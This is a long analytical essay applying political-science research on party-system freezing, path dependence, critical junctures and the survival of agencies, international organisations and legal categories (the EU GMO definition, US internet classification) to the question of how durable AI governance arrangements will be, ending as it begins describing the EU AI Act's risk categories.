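Cleavage theory predicts that new parties will grow where entry is easy, and that old parties will quarrel internally where entry is hard. The prediction fits Britain well, where the voting system makes it hard for a small party with scattered support to win seats. In 2014 experts gave the Conservatives 7.3 out of 10 for internal dissent over Europe, the highest score Hooghe and Marks report. The UK Independence Party rose quickly, but the decisive vote was the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, outside the ordinary contest between parties.

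France had high barriers too, and its governing centre-right party was also badly divided over Europe. But in 2017 Emmanuel Macron's year-old party won the presidency and then the parliamentary election. Once it was ahead, the electoral system that had protected the old parties gave it a large majority of seats. Puleo lists France, along with Italy and the Netherlands, among the few countries whose party systems have been radically transformed. The Netherlands has some of the lowest barriers in Europe, so party systems were transformed under both high and low barriers.

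Chiaramonte and colleagues likewise conclude that settled patterns have declined across the region regardless of countries' institutions. They did not set out to isolate the effect of electoral rules, and 20 countries would allow few comparisons. Still, the evidence suggests that barriers to entry affect how a party system thaws more than whether it does. Small parties accumulate where entry is easy, making the change visible early, but where entry is hard, pressure can build inside the old parties for years and then cause sudden change.

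If AI arrangements work in a similar way, a lack of rivals would be weak evidence that an arrangement is secure. Continued agreement about its purpose among the people inside it would be stronger evidence.

### What stayed frozen, and for how long

The thaw was far from complete. On average, the mainstream party families still won almost two-thirds of the vote in the mid-2010s. Puleo reports that the largest group of Western European party systems still closely resembles what it was 75 years ago. Elsewhere, small changes have accumulated, or the system has absorbed large ones. The German Social Democrats and Norwegian Labour survive as organisations, but with fewer votes and without their old base among industrial workers.

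Economic conflict has also lasted, alongside a newer cultural conflict. Kriesi and Hutter (2026), in *Restructuring party systems in Northwestern Europe*, studied media coverage of election campaigns in Austria, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland from the 1970s to 2022. They found that recent crises, from the euro crisis to the war in Ukraine, had strengthened the cultural divide. In some of the six countries, a green new left and a populist radical right now form opposite poles on cultural questions. But the centre-left and centre-right, though closer together than before, still oppose each other on the economy. Campaign coverage shows what parties argue about in public, however, and may give too much weight to the newest issues.

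In southern Europe, the euro crisis even strengthened the older conflict. Austerity turned attention to jobs, welfare and debt, and by 2017 radical-left parties there had gained more from the discontent than radical-right parties had.

Governments changed later than elections did. Puleo reports that well into the 2010s, familiar parties still governed in mostly familiar combinations, even as voters and parliaments became less predictable. Chiaramonte and Emanuele suspect that governments are following the same trend, only later, and new kinds of coalition in Austria, Spain and several other countries may be early signs that they are right.

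The length of the freeze therefore depends on when we start counting and what we measure. If we count from the 1920s, as Lipset and Rokkan did, votes stayed fairly settled for about fifty years. If class politics settled only in the 1940s, as Emanuele and Marino's data suggest, they stayed settled for closer to thirty. The pattern of competition for government lasted longer, and its clearest break came in the 1990s.

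Chiaramonte and Emanuele found that the strength of cleavages and the number of parties explained most of the change in stability, and that economic performance mattered only in the most recent period. The causes of the thaw, including a shrinking working class and expanding education, had been building long before the banks failed in 2008. The crises that followed sped up a thaw that had begun about forty years earlier.

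## Why early choices persist: critical junctures and path dependence

Lipset and Rokkan could not fully explain how parties had renewed their support from one generation to the next. Since then, sociologists, economists and political scientists have developed a more general theory of why early choices last. In this theory, path dependence explains why a choice becomes harder to reverse, and the idea of a critical juncture explains why some periods offer more choice than others. Both ideas have serious critics.

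### Original causes and sustaining causes

In 1968 Arthur Stinchcombe distinguished two reasons why something may stay the same for a long time. One is a constant cause, which produces the same effect year after year. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, give the example of Latin American miners and oil workers, who worked in isolated enclaves and often went on strike. A country with many such enclaves could have a militant labour movement for decades, whatever its politicians had decided in the past.

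A historical cause acts once, and its effect then sustains itself in a loop:

X → Y → D → Y → D → Y → …

X is the original cause, Y is the institution it creates, and D is something the institution produces that keeps the institution going. Suppose a scandal over recruitment software (X) leads a parliament to require yearly audits (Y). The audits create a profession of auditors (D), who lobby to keep the requirement. Thirty years later, employers may recruit in a completely different way, but the auditors still have a reason to defend the audits because their jobs depend on them.

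Freezing requires a loop of this kind. One can look for D by asking who is organised to defend an AI arrangement or what others have built on it. Collier and Munck treat a constant cause as a rival explanation that researchers must rule out. An AI rule is not frozen if it lasts only because of a constant cause, as the Met Office has.

### Arthur's urn

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) traces path dependence to what economists call increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path increases the benefits of staying on it. He illustrates this with an example from the economist W. Brian Arthur. A large urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

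The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then has two red balls and one blue, so the next draw has a two-in-three chance of being red, and red has a three-in-four chance of ending up in the majority. Later draws change the mix less and less, so it settles, but it can settle at any proportion. A hundred people who each filled an urn this way would probably get a hundred different mixes, ranging from almost all blue to almost all red.

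Intervening early has a much larger effect on the result than intervening late. Red's expected final share equals its current share. Adding one extra red ball at the start therefore raises the expected final share from 50 per cent to 67 per cent, but adding one when the urn has 50 balls of each colour raises it only to 50.5 per cent.

Arthur concluded that nobody can predict the result of such a process at the outset, that early accidents don't cancel out, and that the process may settle on an option worse than one of the alternatives. The urn is an imperfect model of law because red and blue can coexist in any proportion, while a country usually has only one law on a given point. Pierson thinks processes with just two possible end states are probably closer to most real cases.

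Increasing returns also depend on conditions, of which Arthur named four: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that help to fulfil themselves. A laboratory that certifies AI products could meet all four. Its owners must pay for equipment before it tests anything, and its staff get better at applying the existing rules. Its certificates are worth more if buyers everywhere accept them. If firms expect a rival's new certificate to disappear, few will pay for it, which makes it harder for the rival to enter.

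Even so, Collier and Munck point out that a loop can be very likely to repeat each time and still be unlikely to repeat many times in a row. A rule with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting forty years, roughly the period that Lipset and Rokkan described.

A rule is much more likely to last if the risk of its being replaced falls as it ages, as increasing returns would imply. Suppose the risk that legislators replace a rule is one in five in its first year, one in ten in its second, one in fifteen in its third, and so on. The rule then has a 41 per cent chance of lasting forty years. If the risk stayed at one in five, the chance would be about one in 7,500. For any AI arrangement, then, whether it is getting harder to replace each year matters more than how hard it is to replace today.

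### Why politics may be stickier than markets

Arthur wrote mainly about technologies, but Pierson argued that increasing returns are at least as common in politics, and often harder to undo. People who dislike a product can buy another one, but they must obey a law even if they dislike it, and they can change it only by acting together with many others. Organising takes money and effort before it achieves anything, and most people will join only if they expect others to join too. Pierson argued that party systems froze because the established parties had already built their organisations and voters expected them to last.

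Pierson also cites Theda Skocpol's research on American associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. He calls such continuity striking. But the other three-quarters had dropped below the threshold, though some were still large, and the research excluded groups that had never reached it.

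Power can also reinforce itself, because the winners of one contest may be able to rewrite the rules for the next. Politics has no measure of success comparable to profit. Years may pass before anyone can tell whether a policy works, and meanwhile people tend to notice the evidence that fits what they already believe.

Even an obvious mistake may be hard to correct. Public bodies seldom face competitors that could take over their work. Politicians face the difficulties of making a change now, while their successors get the benefits. In 1981, when an adviser raised the long-term finances of Social Security, the American public pension system, President Reagan's budget director declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem". The designers of political institutions also often make them deliberately hard to change because they expect their opponents to win power one day, so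 the number of actors who must agree to a change is often part of the original design.

Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it moved to metric units. Pierson considers this a fairly easy case because switching cost little and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. Some AI rules may be similarly easy to change. Legislators could replace a legal definition by setting a date for the change, but closing a network of certified laboratories would destroy the investment in it.

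### How often do bad choices lock in?

In 1995 the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the idea that inferior options often win through an early lead. Critics had already disputed the best-known examples, including the QWERTY keyboard, by denying that the losing technology was better. Liebowitz and Margolis added the theoretical objection that an outcome is unlucky, but not inefficient in any useful sense, if nobody could have identified a better option at the time. If somebody could have, they argued, investors had a reason to support that option through its early losses and profit later, so markets should make avoidable mistakes rare.

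Pierson accepted that this argument has considerable merit for products, but replied that politics lacks the investors who are supposed to correct the market's mistakes, because nobody can patent a good constitution or buy shares in a better regulator. This reply convincingly removes one reason to think that bad political arrangements rarely lock in, but it doesn't show that they often do.

Good rules can freeze as well as inefficient ones. Showing that a frozen AI rule is a harmful mistake is much harder than showing that it has frozen, because it requires identifying a better alternative that lawmakers could have recognised and adopted at the time.

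### What makes a juncture critical

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen 2007) defines a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome under study. During this period, the usual constraints loosen and powerful people have more options. Their choices narrow what others can do later. The period must be short compared with how long its effects last, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome observed a century later, but not for one observed the following year.

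They consider the small random events of the urn a poor model for politics. Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and chance leads drivers to settle on one side of the road. French authorities, however, introduced a keep-right rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. Some technical standards for AI may spread one firm at a time, as on Arthur's island, but statutes come from a fairly small number of identifiable people.

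A critical juncture can end without change. Capoccia and Kelemen call the period a near miss if decision-makers seriously considered an alternative and narrowly rejected it. Capoccia's earlier research on interwar Europe included both democracies that fell and democracies whose leaders had helped to prevent a collapse. Without the survivors, it would have been hard to tell which decisions affected the outcome. A history of AI governance that covered only the bills that passed would have the same weakness, and would make the resulting laws look more inevitable than they were.

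Capoccia and Kelemen also suggest a way to score how critical a juncture was:

criticalness = (P₂ − P₁) ÷ (1 − ln P₂) × ln (T₂ ÷ T₁)

P₁ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₂ is its probability afterwards. T₁ is the length of the juncture, and T₂ is the time from the end of the juncture to the outcome. The natural logarithm, ln, keeps very old events from scoring high merely because they are old. The score is high if the juncture made an unlikely outcome almost certain and the effects lasted much longer than the juncture.

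They don't expect anyone to calculate real scores, but the time term is useful on its own. The score is zero if the effects have lasted only as long as the juncture, and negative if they have lasted less time and the outcome did become more likely. The AI Act took more than three years to make and has been in force for less time than that, so by this measure it is too early to call its making a critical juncture for any outcome we can observe today.

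### How much was already decided

Dan Slater and Erica Simmons think that accounts like this attribute too much to choice. In 2010 they argued that differences that existed between countries before a shared upheaval, which they call critical antecedents, affect both the options available during it and the long-term results. Lipset and Rokkan had explained party systems similarly, with little attention to individual decisions.

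Capoccia replies in *Critical Junctures* that favourable conditions may exist for a long time without producing change. His example is Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which changed how the country elected its parliament. Demand for reform dated from the mid-eighteenth century, growing in hard times and fading in good ones. Thomas Ertman, who studied the period, concluded that the breakthrough depended on decisions by a few politicians, especially Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington. Capoccia agrees that earlier conditions limit the options, so the dispute is mainly about how much choice they leave.

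Old laws can decide a good deal of AI governance by default. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) describe how American social media platforms handled deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. A 2024 study found that platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. Lawmakers had not chosen this policy for deepfakes. Nagar and Eaves attribute the difference to existing law, which covered the copyright complaints but not the privacy complaints.

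If Slater and Simmons are right, some of what looks like the legacy of recent AI decisions will be the legacy of older copyright, privacy and product law. Influencing the AI debate at its height would then achieve less than the urn model suggests, because those older laws would already have made some outcomes more likely than others.

### Change without a juncture

The main rival to this picture of long calm and short upheaval is gradual change. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) gives the example of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. In the early nineteenth century it was an assembly of hereditary aristocrats. The Labour party wanted to abolish it from 1900 onwards, but never did, despite several opportunities. Instead, the combined effect of several reforms transformed it. A Liberal government reduced its powers in 1911, a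 Conservative one added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. The chamber has even become a significant defender of civil liberties.

Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck and Jacob Hacker have described several forms of gradual change, which Tarrow summarises in *The World Changed Today!* (2017). The table lists the four most relevant to AI and the conditions under which each seems most likely.

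| Form of change | What happens | Example | Most likely when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | The effect of a rule changes while its text stays the same | Inflation shrinks the real value of a fixed fine | The rule rests on a quantity that moves |
| Layering | Reformers add new rules without removing old ones | Appointed members join hereditary ones in the Lords | Strong defenders protect the old rules, or many actors must agree to repeal them |
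| Conversion | People turn an existing body or rule to a new purpose | American contractors use state-secrets rules to withhold evidence in ordinary civil cases | The wording leaves room for interpretation |
| Displacement | A new model spreads and takes over from the old one | Firms move one by one to a rival standard | Rivals can enter easily |

Mahoney and Thelen note that true lock-in is rare, according to important strands of research. They also argue that no institution sustains itself automatically. Those who benefit from an institution must keep gathering political support and settling disputes over its meaning in their favour. On this view, an AI rule still needs strong defenders after lawmakers pass it. The auditors in the earlier example have to win the argument again each time a minister proposes to end the audits.

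Capoccia argues that if institutions were always open to piecemeal change, there would be little reason to study their origins. Tarrow thinks this separates origins from later piecemeal change too sharply. In his account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 loosened the routines of American government, and much of the lasting change then came through small adjustments to rules on secrecy.

Both sides can be right about different features of the same institution. Britain still has an unelected upper chamber, even though its powers, members and role have changed. But if gradual change is the usual pattern, the founding of an AI arrangement matters less than the freezing hypothesis implies. Routine decisions about guidance, budgets and enforcement could together matter just as much, and people who missed the founding would have plenty of later chances to influence the arrangement.

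### Is AI at a critical juncture?

Nagar and Eaves write that AI will "certainly present another critical juncture". They take the idea from *Why Nations Fail*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe a critical juncture as a major event that upsets the balance of political and economic power. Such an event can turn small differences between societies into large ones.

The Black Death is the classic example of a critical juncture. It killed between 30 and 50 per cent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made labour scarce and pushed up wages. Serfdom grew stronger in Eastern Europe, where lords held wages down, and feudalism weakened in the West, where they did not.

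Nagar and Eaves think AI could make countries diverge in a similar way. It affects many industries and changes faster than law does. Access is very unequal, with the United States and China holding over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Governments also disagree about what kind of technology AI is. The United Arab Emirates appointed an AI minister and bought large numbers of chips, Britain built an institute to test for dangers, and others have focused on spreading AI's use. Nagar and Eaves expect more divergence the faster AI improves and the more concentrated it stays.

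This forecast is plausible, but it treats a shock and a critical juncture as the same thing, and Collier and Munck distinguish them. A shock is an event, such as the 2001 attacks, and a critical juncture is a period of institutional innovation that may follow it. They note that even the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics that Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier studied in Latin America. AI may likewise be an enormous shock and still leave many institutions largely unchanged.

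The claim is also too broad to test until we specify which institution it is about. Capoccia and Kelemen stress that a critical juncture for one institution need not be one for another, and AI governance consists of many institutions. European legislators, for example, might settle how to classify AI systems years before governments decide whether to create a strong international body.

The Black Death is an awkward model for anyone who wants to act now, because differences that existed before the plague explain most of the outcome, and the decisions people made after it arrived explain less. Yet Nagar and Eaves urge governments to gather data, plan for several scenarios and close the digital divide. That advice fits better with Capoccia and Kelemen's theory, in which choices during the juncture can change the outcome.

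Governments facing the same technology have chosen quite different institutions, which suggests that they have real options, but nobody can yet show that these choices will last. Some observers expect lasting rules only after a crisis. If they are right, the decisive period may not have begun.

### Why junctures are hard to recognise at the time

Critical junctures are hard to recognize as they happen, because whether a period was critical depends partly on what follows it. Collier and Munck summarize this as "no legacy, no critical juncture". On the morning of the 2001 attacks, Tarrow told David Collier on the phone that the world had changed. Sixteen years later Tarrow still thought so, but admitted that he had spoken out of horror rather than analysis and had not foreseen the legal changes that followed.

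Even decades may not be enough to tell whether a change was a critical juncture. In 2017 political scientists still disagreed about whether the market reforms that Latin American governments had introduced in the 1980s and 1990s had been one for the region's party systems. Kenneth Roberts argued that they had, while Taylor Boas and Robert Kaufman thought it too early to tell. One problem is that the first result of a juncture may provoke a reaction. In some of the Latin American cases, a move to the left led to authoritarian rule on the right, and only then to a more lasting settlement. Early AI laws could likewise provoke a reaction before a lasting settlement is reached.

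It may be easier to measure how open a situation is. The blog post *Spotting Social Change In Real Time* describes surveying people about which institutions they expect in the future and treating disagreement as a sign of a possible juncture. One example is a quarterly survey of 11,500 Afghans that began in 2008, when only 40 per cent expected the army to defeat the Taliban. Researchers could similarly ask firms and officials whether they expect a given AI rule to exist in ten years. The answers would be useful because people who expect a rule to last will invest in complying with it. But they would not show how long the eventual outcome would last, and the Taliban did not retake Kabul until 2021.

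### From parties to regulators

Several forces that kept party systems in place could also preserve AI governance arrangements. In both cases, new organisations are costly to start, and people are reluctant to join one they expect to fail. Incumbents can also influence the rules for newcomers. But the two cases differ greatly, even leaving aside the possibility that AI itself will one day enforce existing rules.

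Agencies and legal categories do not inherit supporters as parties do, so they depend on staff, firms and professions that would lose something if the arrangements changed. Who is organised to defend an arrangement, and what others have built on it, therefore matter even more for AI than for parties. This support may also disappear faster. A voter might stay loyal to a party that had stopped doing much for her, but an auditing firm will probably lose interest in a rule that no longer brings in business.

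Parties must also win back their votes every few years, so a loss of support shows quickly and newcomers get regular chances to enter. A statute normally stays in force until somebody changes it, so it can outlast its support by decades without anyone measuring the decline. But a legislature can repeal a statute, whereas it cannot vote away a party's supporters. The number of actors who must agree to a change therefore matters more for a statute than it did for a party.

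Party systems also depended on a changing base, but the industrial working class shrank over decades. The amount of computation used to train AI models can change far more in a few years, so there is much less time for people to start defending a rule based on it before its effect changes.

The least certain part of the comparison is which period of European party history matches AI governance today. European parties had enrolled most of the electorate by the 1920s, but the interests around AI are still forming. Many of the industries and professions that will depend on AI rules are small, unorganised or don't exist yet, so the Europe of the 1880s may be a better comparison. If so, newcomers could still displace many of today's arrangements, unless insurers, auditors and large buyers commit to those arrangements first.

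## How long agencies, international bodies and regulatory categories have lasted

AI governance arrangements are too new for anyone to measure how long they last, but governments have founded agencies and international bodies for two centuries, and political scientists have counted how many survive. The two best-known American counts seem to contradict each other. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that federal agencies rarely closed, while David Lewis found in 2002 that most did.

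### American agencies

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Kaufman traced 175 organisations that existed within the executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 still existed in 1973. The other 27, or 15 per cent, had gone. That is a loss of about a third of one per cent a year, and at that rate an agency would have an even chance of lasting two hundred years.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, instead followed 426 federal agencies created since 1946, each from its creation until it closed or until the end of 1997. By then 251 had closed, which is 59 per cent, although the article gives 62 per cent. An average of 3.8 per cent closed each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. At Lewis's rate, an agency has an even chance of lasting about 18 years.

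Most of the difference comes from which agencies each of them counted. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 is on neither of Kaufman's lists, so his comparison misses its closure. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traced 63 organisations created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term as president, from 1933 to 1936. More than half were gone within 12 years, and Kaufman's comparison misses all of those closures too.

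Kaufman's agencies were also unusually durable. Many had already survived for decades by 1923, and Boin and colleagues point out that they mostly performed core functions of the state, which change less than the tasks governments took on later. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed, even if its staff and some of its work continued. Some of the 251 closures were therefore thorough reorganisations. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. Lewis accepts that the government rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on.

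Lewis's rate is the better starting point for a new AI agency because it includes agencies that failed early. Kaufman's is more useful for an old agency that does something every government needs.

### What made agencies close

Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of closing was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress as when the parties shared power. It more than tripled if one party had created the agency while in full control and the other party then took full control.

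Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action, probably because closing them required legislation. This is some of the clearest evidence that the number of actors who must agree to a change affects how long an arrangement lasts.

A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 per cent of the New Deal organisations that closed, although Democrats had also created them. Eight were relief organisations, which lasted about eight years on average. The party that created an agency may close it once the emergency has passed, or once the party prefers a different structure. Organisations created by law lasted longer here too, averaging 37 years by 2007, compared with 23 for the rest.

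Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an American agency is most likely to close about five years after it starts work. This could mean that agencies become harder to close as they gather staff, clients and allies, which is what path dependence predicts.

But a falling closure rate is weak evidence of freezing on its own, because the rate could also fall as weak agencies close first. Suppose half of all new agencies have a 10 per cent chance of closing each year and the other half have a 1 per cent chance. The average rate starts at 5.5 per cent. After twenty years it has fallen to about 2.2 per cent because most of the remaining agencies are from the lower-risk half, although no agency has become harder to close.

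### International organisations

Many theories of international relations predict that international organisations will last, partly because of increasing returns. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) tested this prediction on 561 bodies that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets.

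Of the 561 international bodies, 218, or 39 per cent, had ended by 2015. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, a figure that leaves out every organisation still running. Only 47 of the 561 had ended within ten years of their founding, so about 92 per cent lasted at least a decade, a much higher share than among American agencies.

Many of the endings were also less than final, since successors replaced 61 of the organisations and another 40 merged with or were absorbed by an existing body. Members formally dissolved 58. Another 48 became inactive, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted them as dead after ten years without activity. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired. Excluding successions and mergers, the share that ended falls from 39 per cent to about 20 per cent.

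In the 1940s, 29 per cent of existing international organisations ended, compared with 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s. The 1990s endings contradict the premise of the scholar Susan Strange's 1998 question of why international organisations never die.

Organisations with a technical purpose and a worldwide membership lasted best. Of the 47 international organisations that existed when the First World War began, 16 had ended by 1929. Those 16 included nine of the 12 European organisations but only four of the 25 global ones and two of the 19 technical ones. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, and the Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, still exist. The survivors had twice as many members on average as the others, though this may be partly because successful organisations attract members.

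Having strong powers could also help an organisation last. The European commission that controlled shipping on the lower Danube from 1856 had its own ships, police and courts. It survived the First World War and outlived the settlement that created it, although the victors removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey from its membership. It lasted until 1939, when Russia's growing power ended Western control of the river.

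Size and importance also seem to protect an organisation. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major bodies that have ended since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one member's departure may make no difference to an organisation's lifespan, but several departures increase the risk that it will end. If a region's dominant power leaves, the shock can even lead to reforms that strengthen the organisation.

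### Organisations that survive but do little

A body can formally exist for decades without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) covers 70 international organisations that promote free trade among their members, from 1948 to 2013.

Gray rated each organisation every year as alive, "zombie" or dead. An organisation was alive if it had met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and factors such as a common language. It was a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if it had stopped all visible activity. Over the whole period, about 52 per cent of the ratings were alive, 38 per cent zombie and 10 per cent dead.

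Trade is a crude measure of an organisation's work, because it depends on much else. It also misses organisations that have taken on other work. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little for trade after its founding in 1975, but in 1990 it moved into security and intervened in Liberia's civil war. Its peacekeeping system is now widely regarded as the most effective in Africa. A later policy brief by Gray treats change as a separate state, alongside life, stagnation and decline.

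Still, the 38 per cent is a good reason not to count every surviving body as a success. Gray found that organisations with little power to act independently were more likely to become zombies. So were those based in cities where the American government gives its diplomats hardship pay, which Gray used as a sign that good staff would be hard to attract. The Caribbean Community, for example, has struggled to fill senior posts at its headquarters in Guyana. An AI body that cannot compete with technology companies for staff could have the same problem in any city.

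### The EU's category of genetically modified organisms

Nobody keeps a register of legal categories like the American government's register of its agencies, so the evidence on how long categories last comes from individual cases. One of the clearest is the European Union's definition of a genetically modified organism (GMO).

In 1990 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted a directive that defined a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anyone who wanted to sell one needed a risk assessment and official consent. The definition depended on how the organism had been altered, regardless of its properties. The directive exempted mutagenesis, which at the time mostly meant treating seeds with radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants.

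European governments stopped approving new genetically modified crops in late 1998, and the halt lasted until 2004. In 2001, the EU passed a new directive to replace the one governing these crops. It required more monitoring and limited each consent to ten years, but it kept the definition of a genetically modified organism almost word for word, adding only that human beings were not covered.

Other rules and businesses had meanwhile begun to rely on the GMO category. Organic farming rules banned GMOs, EU laws passed in 2003 required labels on food made from them, and retailers sold products as GMO-free. Environmental groups, organic producers and small farmers' unions had reasons to defend the strict rules.

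Gene editing then led to a dispute over the definition. CRISPR, which researchers described in 2012, can change a few letters of DNA at a chosen place without leaving foreign DNA behind. Many plant breeders thought it should fall under the exemption for mutagenesis. The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other groups disagreed and went to court. In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. An edited plant therefore needed authorisation as a GMO, even if it carried the same mutation as an exempt plant produced by radiation.

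Seed companies, plant scientists and the main farming lobby pressed for change. In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the law was not fit for purpose for some of the new techniques, and in July 2023 it proposed a separate regulation. The European Parliament backed an amended version by 307 votes to 263 in February 2024, but the member governments did not agree on a position until March 2025. Negotiators for the two sides reached a deal that December.

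The deal creates a new class of gene-edited plants whose changes could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. The law will treat these plants much like conventional ones, although their seeds must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Other gene-edited plants, including any made to tolerate herbicides, stay under the GMO rules. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so in late 2026 gene-edited plants were still subject to the 2001 directive.

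The category has therefore lasted 36 years, while its contents have changed. A court confirmed that it covered gene editing, and legislators then agreed to remove some forms of gene editing from it. They added a new category on top of the old one, which was easier than reopening a definition that so many others relied on. Organic producers, who had based their own rules on that definition, kept most of what they wanted.

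It is less clear how much of this persistence counts as freezing. The labels and the organic rules gave people new reasons to defend the category, as path dependence predicts. But many Europeans distrusted genetically modified food throughout this period, and that distrust could have kept strict rules in place even if nothing else had come to depend on them.

### Telecommunications or information service?

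In the American case, by contrast, officials moved the same product back and forth between two categories that did not change. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 distinguishes a telecommunications service, which carries a customer's information without changing it, from an information service, which lets people store, retrieve or process information. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, had already drawn a similar line between "basic" and "enhanced" services in 1980.

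The choice matters a lot because companies that sell a telecommunications service are common carriers, so they must serve all customers on fair terms and the FCC can regulate them closely. Information services have very few of these duties. Internet access has features of both, because it carries data but also comes with functions such as looking up the address of a website. Congress did not clearly say which category it belonged in.

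| Date | Who decided | Classification of internet access |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | FCC (for cable connections) | Information service |
| February 2015 | FCC, Democratic majority, 3–2 | Telecommunications service |
| December 2017 | FCC, Republican majority, 3–2 | Information service |
| April 2024 | FCC, Democratic majority, 3–2 | Telecommunications service |
| January 2025 | Federal appeals court | Information service |

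The main dispute was over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow down particular websites. In 2014 an appeals court struck down the FCC's main net neutrality rules because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies that the FCC had classified as information services. The FCC responded in 2015 by changing the classification.

Cable and telephone companies fought to keep internet access classified as an information service, while consumer groups and many websites fought to change that. Neither side had to abolish the categories to win. Changing the definitions would have required both houses of Congress and the president, but reclassifying internet access required only three of the FCC's five commissioners. So the definitions stayed the same for three decades, and after 2015 the classification changed whenever the other party gained a majority on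 the commission.

The courts had made this possible through a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2005 to uphold the 2002 decision, and an appeals court used it in 2016 to uphold the opposite decision of 2015. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024. An appeals court in Ohio then decided for itself what the 1996 Act meant, and ruled on 2 January 2025 that internet access is an information service. Advocacy groups announced in August 2025 that they would not take the case to the Supreme Court.

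Twenty years of lobbying had failed to settle the classification, but it may now last much longer because judges have changed how they read all regulatory laws. To change it, a future FCC would have to persuade another appeals court, the Supreme Court or Congress. Some of the protections survive in state law. California's 2018 net neutrality law, for example, remained in force after the federal rules had gone.

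### Base rates for a new AI arrangement

These records give rough starting estimates that readers can adjust for a particular case. The ten-year figure for American agencies is calculated as if they always close at Lewis's average rate.

| Type of arrangement | Chance of lasting ten years | Longer record |
|---|---|---|
| American federal agency (Lewis) | About 68% | 59% of those created since 1946 had closed by the end of 1997 |
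| New Deal organisation (Boin and colleagues) | Slightly over 50% | 25% still existed in 2007 |
| International organisation (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | About 92% | 39% of those founded between 1815 and 2005 had ended by 2015 |
| Legal category | Unknown | The GMO definition is 36 years old, and the American internet categories are 30 |

Two categories are too few to estimate a survival rate, and they probably make categories look more durable than they are. People remember these two because they lasted and caused long disputes, so relying on them repeats the weakness of Kaufman's list. A definition that a legislature dropped after three years would be much harder to find. The two cases do suggest that once a category is widely used, its wording can last for decades while legislators, regulators and judges change what it covers.

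Public bodies for AI differ from the ones in these studies. Lewis left out advisory and research bodies, and much of what governments have set up for AI advises or does research. Many AI bodies also lack a statute of their own, and in Lewis's data agencies without one were roughly twice as likely to close. Most are only two or three years old, so if they follow the American pattern, they will soon reach the ages at which closure is most likely. On the other hand, Lewis found fewer closures in years when the government was creating many agencies, and governments are still expanding their work on AI.

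The 92 per cent figure is probably too high for some of the new international bodies. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted only organisations that states had founded directly by agreement, not those created by other international organisations. An earlier study covering 1981 to 1992 found that the second type ended at a significantly higher rate. The UN's scientific panel on AI is of this second type, since the General Assembly created it.

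The largest difference between AI categories and earlier regulatory categories is how soon the technology changes after the law is written. The GMO definition had been in force for 22 years before CRISPR arrived, so regulators, retailers and organic farmers had plenty of time to build on it. An AI category may face a comparable technical change within two or three years of becoming law.

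## The EU AI Act's risk categories

The EU's AI Act faced its first large technical change before it became law. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the Commission's 2021 proposal. They kept the proposal's risk categories and added a separate chapter for models like the one behind ChatGPT. They kept the categories again when they first revised the Act in 2026.

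### The four categories

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm that their use could do to health, safety or fundamental rights:

- Prohibited practices. Nobody may use AI in the EU for social scoring, for example, or to read employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, counts nine banned practices.
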